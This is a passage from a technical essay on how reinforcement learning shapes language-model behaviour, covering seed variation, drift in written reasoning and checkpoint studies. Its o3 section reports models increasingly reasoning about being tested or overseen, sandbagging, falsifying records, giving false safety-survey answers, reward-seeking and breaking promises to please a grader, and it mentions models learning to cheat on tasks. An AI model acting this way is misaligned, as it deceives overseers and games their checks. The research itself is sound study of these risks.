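Even fitness does not always converge. The 12 founders were close relatives, but *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* (Smith, Smith and colleagues) reports that both distant ancestry and recent adaptation affect the fitness that bacteria reach. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount et al., 2018) reviews experiments of this type and finds that repeatable outcomes are common, but concludes that selection becomes less able to make lineages converge as they accumulate differences. By analogy, even if copies of one pretrained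 model converge under a reward, models from different families might not.

### The same design for trained models

To apply this design to AI, an experimenter would take several starting models and train several copies of each with the same reward, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The experimenter would then measure a trait that increases the reward and one that does not affect it.

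This invented example has two starting models and two repeats of each. Before training, the first model scores 20 on both traits and the second scores 60 on both.

| | Rewarded trait | Unrewarded trait |
|---|---|---|
| First model, before → after | 20 → 88 and 90 | 20 → 5 and 35 |
| Second model, before → after | 60 → 89 and 91 | 60 → 95 and 65 |
| Mean shift | +49.5 | +10 |
| Gap between starts, before → after | 40 → 1 | 40 → 60 |
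| Gap between repeats | 2 | 30 |

The mean shift is the change in the overall average, which rises from 40 to 89.5 for the rewarded trait. The gap between starts is the difference between the average results from each starting model, which is 1 for the rewarded trait (89 against 90) and 60 for the unrewarded one (20 against 80). The gap between repeats is the difference between two runs from the same starting model.

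Training almost erased the original difference on the rewarded trait, as optimisation dominance predicts. On the unrewarded trait, the difference grew by half, which corresponds to a β of 1.5 in the regression suggested earlier. Chance also had a large effect, since two runs from the same model ended 30 points apart. Because of that gap, the censored model does not meet Orzack and Sober's requirement that it fit every individual equally well.

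Part of the gap between starts may itself be due to chance, because each average comes from only two runs. If σ is the standard deviation of runs from one starting model and n is the number of repeats, the gap between two averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

For the unrewarded trait, the repeats give an estimate of 450 for σ², so the standard error is about 21 points, and the observed gap of 60 is nearly three times as large. But four runs give only a rough estimate of σ. By a standard t-test, a gap this large would appear about 11% of the time even if the starting models made no difference. With four repeats of each model and the same averages and scatter, that would fall to about 0.7%.

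The mean shift includes every average effect of training, whether or not the reward caused it, so control runs with random rewards are useful here too. The mean shift can also be small even when individual runs change a lot in opposite directions. In the invented example, the average unrewarded score rises by only 10 points, but one run gains 35 and another loses 15.

Choosing the starting models is difficult because models that behave alike may still respond differently to training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes models that were trained on different text at the end of pretraining but closely matched in refusals, instruction-following and capability after supervised fine-tuning. Identical preference tuning then reduced their refusals by different amounts, and GRPO produced the same kind of divergence.

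### Earlier evidence from supervised training

Researchers had found large differences between repeated runs before RLVR became common. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. On ordinary test questions, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On questions that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

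D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on data like the training data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in random seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones.

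In an experiment structured almost like the bacterial one, they also pretrained BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy across the 100 models ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation between a model's gender associations for different jobs and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

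The published statistics imply that the pretraining seed accounts for roughly 70% of the variance in accuracy, which fine-tuning targeted, and only about a quarter of the variance in gender associations. But all the accuracies lay within half a point, so the seed made little difference to accuracy despite its large share of the variance. Experimenters should therefore report the size of the differences as well as the share of variance each factor explains.

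### Repeated reinforcement learning runs

More recent studies have repeated reinforcement learning itself, usually three times. The runs often agree closely on the rewarded trait. *WinDOM* (2026) reports three GRPO runs that trained a small model to locate items on a computer screen. All three started from the same weights, and the seed determined each run's 8,000 prompts, their order and the sampled answers. Final accuracy differed by at most 0.9 percentage points on each of three tests.

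*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) covers models trained to write code. Across three seeds, the standard deviation was at most about 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and between 0.7 and 1 for one with 7 billion. The share of programs that failed by exceeding resource limits varied somewhat more. In one version of the larger model's training, it was 17.3% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. But the differences between versions followed the same pattern with every seed, so this side effect of the reward was repeatable.

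Other traits can vary much more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that trained a model to reason in Greek, with the same settings but different seeds. The reasoning was entirely in Greek every time, and its average length stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, and two of the runs differed by more than 20 points on a logic test. An experimenter therefore can't assume that one trait is stable across seeds because another is.

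*Why2Speak* trained a model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. Under the accuracy reward, the measure of the model's reliance on reasoning changed sign between runs, although each run's result was statistically significant.

Testing one trained model on hundreds of examples measures that model precisely but gives little information about what another run would produce. The study therefore recommends treating each training run, rather than each test example, as one observation. Runs with the second reward, which also favoured dependence on reasoning, averaged +0.084, compared with +0.029 for the accuracy reward and +0.126 before training. The difference between the two rewards is about as large as its standard error, so these runs can't show whether the second reward worked.

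Detecting an effect can take many runs. In the Greek experiment, average accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs. By the study's calculation, detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. The standard deviation is also very uncertain because it was estimated from three runs. Its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

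A model can start to cheat on its tasks at different times in repeated runs with the same settings, so *SimHack* (2026) treats the starting time as a probability distribution. Two runs might look very different at a given step even if the model would eventually cheat in both.

Larger models may be less sensitive to chance. The 32-billion-parameter coding model varied less than the smaller one, and pretraining shows a similar pattern. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models pretrained with different seeds. Early in training, the models' predictions quickly became more alike, then less alike. Later they slowly converged again, faster in the larger models and not at all in the smaller ones. But pretraining scores a model on its predictions, so this result does not show that scale would reduce variation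 in traits that training ignores.

### Why written reasoning can drift

A model's written reasoning is a good place to look for such variation, because RLVR usually scores only the final answer. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller of Saarland University study how far this reasoning can move away from ordinary human language. If x is a question, z the reasoning and y the answer, they define a model's language drift as

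$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y\mid x)\,\log\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right]$$

where P is the probability that a person would write that reasoning and answer, and π is the probability that the model would. This is the KL divergence between human language and the model, averaged over questions. It becomes large when the model almost never writes things that people would write.

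Their first theorem concerns RLVR. They represent a training run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. Let π₀ be the starting model, and let π\* be a policy that always writes the reasoning a person would be least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to earn the reward. Now consider the sequence

$$\pi_n = \frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0 + \frac{n}{n+1}\,\pi^*$$

As n grows, the model chooses the best answer more often, so its expected reward never falls. But the probability of every more natural response shrinks in proportion to 1/(n+1). Each tenfold increase in n adds roughly 2.3 to the drift, without limit. The reward can't prevent this because it doesn't depend on the reasoning.

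Supervised fine-tuning limits drift because the example text includes the reasoning, and the training loss becomes very large if the model gives that text almost no probability. Sullivan and Koller represent supervised training as a sequence of models whose loss never rises, and prove that drift then has a finite upper limit. The limit depends on the starting model and on how far the examples are from ordinary language, so it could still be high.

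These theorems compare what the two kinds of training allow, not what they usually produce. The sequence in the first proof does not come from a learning algorithm. A real run can reinforce only text that the model samples, and the model would hardly ever sample the least human-like reasoning possible. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular supervised run could drift more than a particular RLVR run. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

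The first theorem also leaves out a KL penalty. With a penalty of strength β and a reward between 0 and 1, the earlier formula for the optimal policy implies that that policy's drift exceeds the starting model's by at most 1/β. A weak penalty can still allow a large increase, up to 25 when β is 0.04.

### Separate runs and separate styles

Sullivan and Koller expected drift mainly on tasks that the starting model can't yet do, because training then has to find new behaviour and may change the language along with it. To test this, they trained three small pretrained models on school-level word problems, each five times with RLVR and five times with supervised fine-tuning, for 30 runs.

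After answering, the starting models went on to invent and answer further questions, and the checker scored only the last answer. Qwen's last answer was right in 20% of cases, and its first answer was right in another 41%. RLVR raised its accuracy to 79%, and about two-thirds of that gain could have come from learning to stop after the first answer. Llama and Gemma rarely gave a correct answer anywhere, so they had more to learn. RLVR raised Llama's accuracy from 2% to 23% and Gemma's from 1% to 12%.

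To measure how easy the reasoning was to follow, the team cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and had other models predict the answer it was leading to, without being given the question. One test used three publicly released models, and the other used the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training. The table gives the score for reasoning after RLVR minus the score for reasoning after supervised training, combined across the cut-off points.

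| Readers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Other runs of the same model | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

For Llama and Gemma, reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised training, even when the team compared versions with similar accuracy. Runs of the same model were also worse at following one another's reasoning after RLVR. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run developed its own way of writing, although all five had the same starting model and data. Qwen, which had less to learn, showed almost no extra drift, and its RLVR runs were much better at following one another's reasoning than its supervised runs were.

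This fits the pattern in the bacteria. Accuracy across the five RLVR runs had a standard deviation of only 4 points for Llama and 1 for Gemma and Qwen, while the unrewarded language seems to have varied more. But accuracy did not converge between starting models, which ended at 12%, 23% and 79%, so the starting model affected the rewarded trait much more than chance did.

The evidence for separate languages is only suggestive. The supervised runs all imitated the same worked solutions, which could make their reasoning easier for one another to follow, while the RLVR runs had no such shared examples. Low scores could also mean that every RLVR run wrote in a similar but less informative style. In the published examples, Llama after RLVR often restates each quantity in a full sentence before calculating anything. Half of a text like this may contain less of the calculation, making the answer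 harder to guess even if the writing is clear. A more direct test would check whether each run can follow its own reasoning better than that of the other runs.

The drift was also mild. One RLVR-trained Llama model gave $100 as the cost of a dog rather than of grooming it, but a person can easily read nearly all the examples. The evidence linking drift to unfamiliar tasks is weaker still, because it depends on comparing one Qwen model with two others that differ from it in many ways. Giving one starting model both familiar and unfamiliar tasks would test the link better.

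### Whether limiting drift must reduce reward

Sullivan and Koller's third theorem is that, for any limit on language drift, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward. They conclude that training can't both prevent drift and maximise reward. This seems to be bad news for developers, who want to read a model's reasoning to check what it is trying to do.

The proof is valid, but it depends on the definition of drift above. It also assumes that a person has at least a tiny probability of writing any possible text, including every wrong answer. The best policy never gives a wrong answer, so it gives zero probability to something a person might write. Its drift is then infinite under that definition, even if its reasoning is ordinary.

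The drift measure counts being more accurate than people as a change in language, even when every sentence the model writes is normal human writing. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the reasoning that people write for each answer but chooses the right answer more often. If the model is right 99% of the time, its drift is 0.14. If it is wrong once in a million attempts, its drift is about 1.06, and drift keeps rising without limit as errors become rarer.

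Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a task people usually get wrong, a model that kept typical human reasoning but gave correct answers would have to use the words in a new sense. But a model could instead write the correct reasoning that people only occasionally produce, without changing what any word means.

The paper's definitions even allow a model to keep the human distribution of reasoning exactly and always give the best answer, which earns the maximum reward. In a real network, the answer depends on calculations the model does while writing, so restricting what it writes might make some answers harder to find. The theorem doesn't include that dependence or estimate how much a particular limit would reduce the reward, and the paper doesn't test this experimentally.

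The better evidence for a trade-off comes from trained systems. The paper cites the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, who found that discouraging it from mixing languages made its reasoning more readable but lowered its performance. It also cites a study in which removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced their accuracy. These results show that some models perform worse under current methods when their reasoning is made more readable, but a different starting model or readability reward might avoid the loss. To measure the loss, an experimenter could train several copies of each starting model with a reward for readable reasoning and several without it, then compare the difference in accuracy with the usual variation between repeated runs.

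## Adding reinforcement learning and tracking behaviour

To find out whether the starting model's influence is still fading when training stops, an experimenter can train one model with reinforcement learning on a fixed reward, save copies (checkpoints) along the way, and run the same tests of rewarded and unrewarded behaviour on each copy. A comparison of finished models can't show this because it measures each model only at the end of training.

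The most useful measurement is the gap in behaviour between runs from different starting models. If the gap falls from 40 points to 20 after 1,000 updates and to 10 after 2,000, it is heading towards zero, as optimisation dominance predicts. If it falls to 20 and is still 19 after 10,000 updates, part of the starting difference remains. The experimenter should also record how often each behaviour occurs and how far the model's outputs have moved from the starting model's.

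Several other things change during a long run, so the design needs controls, including a copy of the model trained on random rewards, as in the comparison of model families. Answer length can change, and longer answers give a behaviour more chances to appear. If a remark has a 1% chance of appearing in each 100 words, it will appear in about 5% of 500-word answers and about 18% of 2,000-word answers. The mix of questions can also change, because some developers drop questions the model has mastered. Later checkpoints then train on harder questions under the same scoring rule.

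The way a model is tested can also hide drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) covers supervised fine-tuning on data with a varying share of harmful examples. At 75%, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a test of self-interest drifted by about 30 points when the model answered directly, but by about one point when it reasoned first. Testing every checkpoint both ways would guard against this.

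### How reward grows with training

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) to study how reward grows. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. After an early period of fast improvement, its success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

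$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here C is the computing time so far, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the time needed for half the total gain, and B measures how efficiently the model approaches the ceiling.

Suppose the success rate starts at 0.2, the ceiling is 0.6 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours. If B is 2, the model makes 90% of its total gain in 6,000 hours but needs about 19,900 hours to make 99% of it. If B is 1, it needs 18,000 and 198,000 hours. The curve therefore looks almost flat for most of a long run, and unrewarded behaviour can change a lot in that time.

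The curve can forecast reward well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and its forecast for the next 50,000 closely matched the results. The estimated ceiling on reward was 0.645.

Different training recipes had different ceilings, even with the same model, questions and reward. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches, a higher limit on answer length and some changes to the update rule also raised it. Three repeats of one recipe had ceilings within about 0.015 of one another, so a difference of 0.09 is unlikely to be due to chance.

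A plateau in reward therefore doesn't mean that the model has found the best policy. The run that levelled off near 0.52 scored lower than the same network could with better arithmetic, and both scores were far below the near-perfect score of a policy that always answers correctly. The recipe is a non-selective factor that affects even the rewarded trait, though it seems to matter less among good recipes. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices and then undid them one at a time, most versions reached similar ceilings.

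Estimates of a ceiling also depend on the chosen curve. A different standard curve, fitted to most of the first half of the long run, predicted a ceiling of 1.0. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a curve with a ceiling and one that rises indefinitely both fitted its training results well. Nobody can observe the true ceiling, so *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) treats fitted ceilings as a supplement to long runs, not a substitute.

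Shen and colleagues avoided estimating a ceiling in much of their chess work, because most of their runs stopped well before levelling off. Over that range they used a straight line:

$$R(C) = R_{\mathrm{ref}} + b\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

R_ref is the score at a reference amount of computing, C_ref, and every tenfold increase in computing adds b to the score. Models with more pretraining had a higher b. If one model gains 5 points for each tenfold increase and another gains 8, the gap between them widens by 3 points each time. So starting differences in the trait that the reward measured grew with more reinforcement learning over the range tested. They could shrink later if the models approached a shared ceiling, although the ceilings estimated for the chess models suggest that they wouldn't.

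### How far the model moves

Reinforcement learning can raise reward a lot while changing a model fairly little. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, some with reinforcement learning (GRPO with no KL penalty) and others with supervised fine-tuning. Among versions that did equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities.

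To find out why, the team built a small image classifier to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many policies earned full reward. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and the team measured how much of that ability it lost. The KL divergence between the trained and starting models, measured only on the digit task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. Measures of how much the classifier's weights had changed accounted for 58% at most, so an experimenter who tracks distance from the starting model should compare outputs instead of weights.

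Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it has just produced. They tested this with two more algorithms. One learned only from the model's own correct answers, ignoring its mistakes, and behaved much like GRPO. The other learned from outside examples of both good and bad answers and behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. On the digit task, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the team chose the correct labels closest to the starting model. Staying close to the starting model therefore seems to matter more than reinforcement learning itself.

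They also prove that, under certain conditions, training on a pass-or-fail reward leads to the perfect policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If the network can represent every policy, this is the filtered model that Dymetman described, which keeps the starting model's relative probabilities for correct answers. The result would be strong evidence against dominance, but the proof assumes an idealised form of training that repeatedly discards wrong answers and refits the model to the rest.

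Ordinary gradient ascent can end up further from the starting model than the filtered model is. In the earlier example with two correct answers, it moved their probabilities from 60% and 30% to about 91% and 9%. This gives a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.27, against about 0.11 for the filtered model. The theorem is therefore not a reliable guide to which correct answer will dominate, but the experiments still show that reinforcement learning moved these models less than ordinary supervised training did.

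A model's behaviour can change in important ways while the KL divergence stays small. If a harmful behaviour rises from 1% of answers to 5%, the divergence can be as low as 0.04, whereas it is at least 0.49 if a harmless habit of style rises from 50% to 95%. An experimenter therefore has to measure important behaviours separately.

Longer runs may move a model further from its starting point. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, an earlier project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks. They report that the model found solution strategies beyond the starting model's abilities. ProRL used a KL penalty and reset the policy during training. If a reset makes the penalty measure distance from a recent checkpoint, the penalty no longer holds the model near its starting point. The experimenter should therefore keep measuring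 distance from the original model, whichever model the penalty uses as its reference.

### Traits that change along with reward

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes an effect in language models where a trait becomes more or less common because it tends to occur in the same answers as something the reward favours. The paper introduces this effect with the example of silver foxes, which the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding for tameness alone in 1959. Within a few generations, some also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

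They track this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a population's average trait changes under selection. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, T its average across all answers, and ω the factor by which one update multiplies an answer's probability. The new average is the old average of ωs. Since probabilities must still add up to 1, ω averages 1, and the change is

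$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

For example, suppose 30% of answers include an apology, and an update makes each of those answers 1.2 times as likely. Apologies then appear in 36% of answers, a rise of 6 points, and the covariance is 0.06. The update may have favoured the answers with apologies only because they contained better arithmetic. For traits inside the network, the full equation has a second term, because an update can change how the network represents the trait.

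Soubki and colleagues tested this by giving a small Qwen model multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, ran each condition three times, and included a control with no suggestions. They then measured how much the model's answers followed wrong suggestions.

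Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. Suggestions hardly influenced models trained without them, or with ones that were right 10% or 25% of the time (25% is chance with four options).

This result is mixed evidence on whether optimisation pressure dominates. The suggestions in training were right half the time, so a model that copied them would score 50%, compared with 25% for guessing. The reward and the training questions therefore explain much of the copying. But a model that did the arithmetic correctly would score 100%, so anyone predicting behaviour from the best policy would have expected no copying of wrong suggestions in any condition. The runs lasted only 100 updates, so longer training might have replaced copying with arithmetic.

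A second experiment tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 training updates on school-level maths. Features that were more active in correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those more active in wrong answers became weaker. Most of this change happened within the first three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving afterwards. An experimenter who saved only a few checkpoints could therefore miss it.

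The Price equation closely matched the measured changes in both experiments, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the equation is true by definition and calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the update. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe it as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them. A covariance can also arise by chance or from a quirk of the algorithm, which is another reason to include runs with random rewards.

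*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) proposes a way to forecast, before training, whether reinforcement learning will teach a model to bluff. It uses the model's starting success rate and the reward available for the competing behaviour to predict which behaviour the model will end up with. In Orzack and Sober's terms, this method is an uncensored model.

### Checkpoints from OpenAI's o3

The most detailed public record of unrewarded behaviour in a leading developer's training run concerns o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined checkpoints from a stretch of reinforcement learning that came before o3's safety training and aimed to improve the model's abilities.

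They gave the checkpoints alignment tests, which are scenarios that check for misaligned behaviour. This stretch of training included no alignment tests, but the share of responses in which the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. A broader category, reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen, became more common on both kinds of test.

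In a scenario about falsifying records, the model reasoned about grading and oversight steadily more often while the length of its reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning does not explain the rise. The model also did not get significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked directly. This suggests that training changed how readily it brought up grading and oversight more than its ability to recognise a test.

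The model's actions sometimes changed much less than what it wrote. In a scenario about giving false answers to a safety survey, the share of misaligned actions fluctuated but stayed high, with no significant net change. In many of the other alignment scenarios, the share rose or stayed similarly high.

Later training, including safety training, had opposite effects in two scenarios, which an average over scenarios would have hidden. Between the last of these checkpoints and the released model, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the records scenario, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a scenario that tested for deliberate underperformance, the same reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

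All the rates for reasoning depend on what the model writes down. The meanings of some words also drifted during the run. "Scoreboard", for instance, increasingly referred to whatever was grading the model, so searching for fixed keywords could have given misleading trends.

A companion post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, describes a simpler test of behaviour. The user asks for one kind of number, such as an odd one, but a stray-looking note in the prompt indicates that a different kind will earn reward. Later checkpoints followed the note more often, including when it used a word related to reward, such as "score" or "grade", but not when it used a word for something undesirable, such as "cost". The late checkpoint followed the note more often than the early one across different wordings of the instructions, so the model was not just copying any number it saw.

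Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used a stronger design on checkpoints from the same run. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise.

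| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it if documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint might have been more responsive to documents of any kind. To test this, the team used documents about coding style and tested the models on 14 sets of coding tasks. The models' average tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while their preferences between other authorities changed less. The strength of the trend varied between tasks.

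In these experiments, behaviour came to depend more on reward as training continued, which seems to favour optimisation dominance. But the behaviour depended on what the model believed about the reward, and the team changed those beliefs with documents alone. Even a model that cares only about reward can behave in ways the real reward doesn't favour if it has learned something false about its grader. We would have to know what the model had read, as well as how its developers scored it, to predict its behaviour.

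### Toy scaling laws for reward-seeking

The post *Physics of RL* offers a mathematical account of when a model will start reasoning about reward. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve such reasoning and those that rely on skills specific to the task. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, and a and b are the average rewards of the two kinds, the expected reward is

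$$R = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Reward-seeking starts out rare but may have an advantage, a − b, over task-specific skills. With more training, both kinds of attempt can earn full reward, so neither is better in the end. Most early attempts use task-specific skills, so those skills get most of the practice and may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common.

Training on more kinds of task can change which tendency dominates the model's behaviour. If the habit of reasoning about reward carries over between tasks, every task strengthens it, while task-specific skills may have to develop separately for each task.

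A simplified version shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the model trains on N kinds of task at once, the habit carries over fully and the task-specific skills not at all. Under ordinary gradient ascent, while p is small,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx N\,(a-b)\,p^2$$

Dividing by p² and adding up over time shows that 1/p falls by a total of NG, where G is the advantage on one task added up until the other skills catch up. Reward-seeking therefore takes over only if NG is larger than about 1/p₀, where p₀ is its starting share. The number of tasks needed is roughly

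$$N^* \approx \frac{1}{p_0\,G}$$

If G is 20, a model that starts with reward-seeking in one attempt in 1,000 needs about 50 kinds of task for reward-seeking to become common, and a model that starts with one in 10,000 needs about 500. With fewer, reward-seeking stays rare however long training continues. The simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar trade-off between the starting rate and the number of kinds of task, which is approximately a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

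In this account, the starting model matters a great deal near the line. Far to one side of it, models with quite different starting points all become reward-seekers, and far to the other side none of them do. The account also implies that training more on the same tasks and training on more varied tasks are different experiments, so an experimenter who increases both at once can't tell which one changed the model.

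The account depends on strong assumptions. If task-specific skills carry over better than reward-seeking does, more variety in the tasks can have the opposite effect. The equations also assume that getting better at a task in one way does not help with the other, which the post calls probably unrealistic. A commenter objected that they ignore how hard each skill is to learn. No experiment has yet tested the law. The post suggests fine-tuning models to start with different rates of reward-seeking, measuring how well each kind of attempt works, and then training them on different numbers of tasks.

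### What one training run can show

The o3 studies followed a single run, with no second starting model and no copy trained on random rewards. They are good evidence that behaviour can change from the starting model's even when the reward doesn't target it, but they can't show how much of the change came from the reward. Pretraining text about AI tests might have made o3 unusually ready to learn this kind of reasoning, and the mix of tasks might have mattered more than the scoring rule.

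Many checkpoints from one run don't solve this problem, because each checkpoint contains all the updates before it. A chance shift early in training therefore carries over to every later measurement and can look like a trend. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that more recent OpenAI runs also showed more reasoning about grading and oversight over time, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But models from one developer, like models from one family, are not fully independent tests.

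The steady rate of misaligned actions in the survey scenario is also ambiguous. The starting model's tendency might have survived training, training might have raised the rate in some ways and lowered it in others, or any starting model might have ended at the same rate.

A developer could resolve much of this without pretraining another model. They could lightly fine-tune two copies of an early checkpoint, making reasoning about grading more common in one and less common in the other. Running the same reinforcement learning several times from each copy would then separate the effect of the starting rate from chance.

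## Comparing trained policies with computed optima

For some simple tasks, researchers can calculate the policy that earns the most reward and measure how far a trained model's behaviour is from it. Checkpoints show how behaviour changes during training, but not this distance. The comparison is the most direct test of whether optimisation pressure dominates behaviour, and it closely resembles the tests ecologists run on foraging animals.

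The comparison needs two measurements. The optimality gap is the difference in expected reward between the trained policy and the best one. The direction of error is the way the model's choices differ from the best choices, such as waiting too long or switching too soon. If the reward alone determines behaviour, the errors should be small, and they should favour one direction only if mistakes in that direction lose less reward.

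An optimality gap also depends on how researchers test the model. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) reports gaps of 3%, 15% and 15% on tasks lasting 5, 10 and 15 steps, after supervised fine-tuning. The prompts in these tests included two examples of the best policy in action. The gap on the 5-step tasks was about 20% when the examples showed random behaviour instead.

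### A puzzle with a known best policy

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a text game in which an obstacle, such as a locked chest, blocks the way out of a room. Two tools lie beside it, such as a key and a hammer. The key is the usual tool and normally works 80% of the time, but in a share v of cases the rule has changed, so that the key never works and the hammer always does. The player sees the same message whenever the key fails, and so can't tell bad luck from a changed rule.

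If the rule has not changed, the key fails k times in a row with probability 0.2^k. If it has changed, the key always fails. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the rule has changed after k failures is

$$B(k) = \frac{v}{v + (1-v)\,0.2^k}$$

When v is 0.05, one failure raises this from 5% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 21%. A second failure raises it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04), or about 57%.

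A player with one attempt left should choose the hammer when B is above 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, because the hammer works with probability B and the key with probability 0.8(1 − B). The best policy is therefore to try the key twice and then switch. If v is 0.3, a single failure raises B to 0.68, and the player should switch after that failure.

The team pretrained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player that hedged. When its belief that the rule had changed was 57%, it switched 57% of the time, although always switching would have won more often. The models learned to hedge the same way. The team then trained them with GRPO, with no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time.

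| Chance of a changed rule | Failures so far | Belief that it has changed | Best policy | Switched before RL | Switched after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | Keep the key | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | Switch | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | Switch | 67% | 84% |

Training with the same reward made switching rarer where it lowered the expected reward and more common where it raised it. In a related set of runs, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the starting models and the best policy. These results favour optimisation dominance, especially since most winning games used the key and training might simply have strengthened that habit. The remaining errors all lean towards the starting models' hedging, but the runs lasted only 200 updates, and longer training might have removed them.

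The game also shows that policies with similar rewards can behave very differently. Suppose v is 5% and a player holding both tools has three attempts. If it always uses the key, it wins 0.95 × (1 − 0.2³), or 94.2% of games. If it switches after two failures, it wins 0.95 × (1 − 0.2²) + 0.05, or 96.2%. A player that never learned to switch would therefore score only two percentage points below the best policy, even though it made the wrong choice every time the key had failed twice.

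With exactly three attempts, some policies tie. Using the key, then the hammer, then the key again also wins 96.2% of games, because any order of two key attempts and one hammer attempt wins equally often. The tie disappears if the player doesn't know how many attempts remain, because its best policy is then to use whichever tool is more likely to work on each attempt.

### When the right action is rare

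Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues next made early switching rarer in the pretraining games while keeping the reward and the best policy the same. They replaced most of the hedging player's games with those of a player that switched only after four failures, too late to help under the time limits used in reinforcement learning.

Nine of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch when the pretraining games showed a switch in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures. None of 90 runs learned to switch when the rate was 1 in 232 or lower. In those 90 runs, reinforcement learning cut the starting models' small probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the key kept winning.

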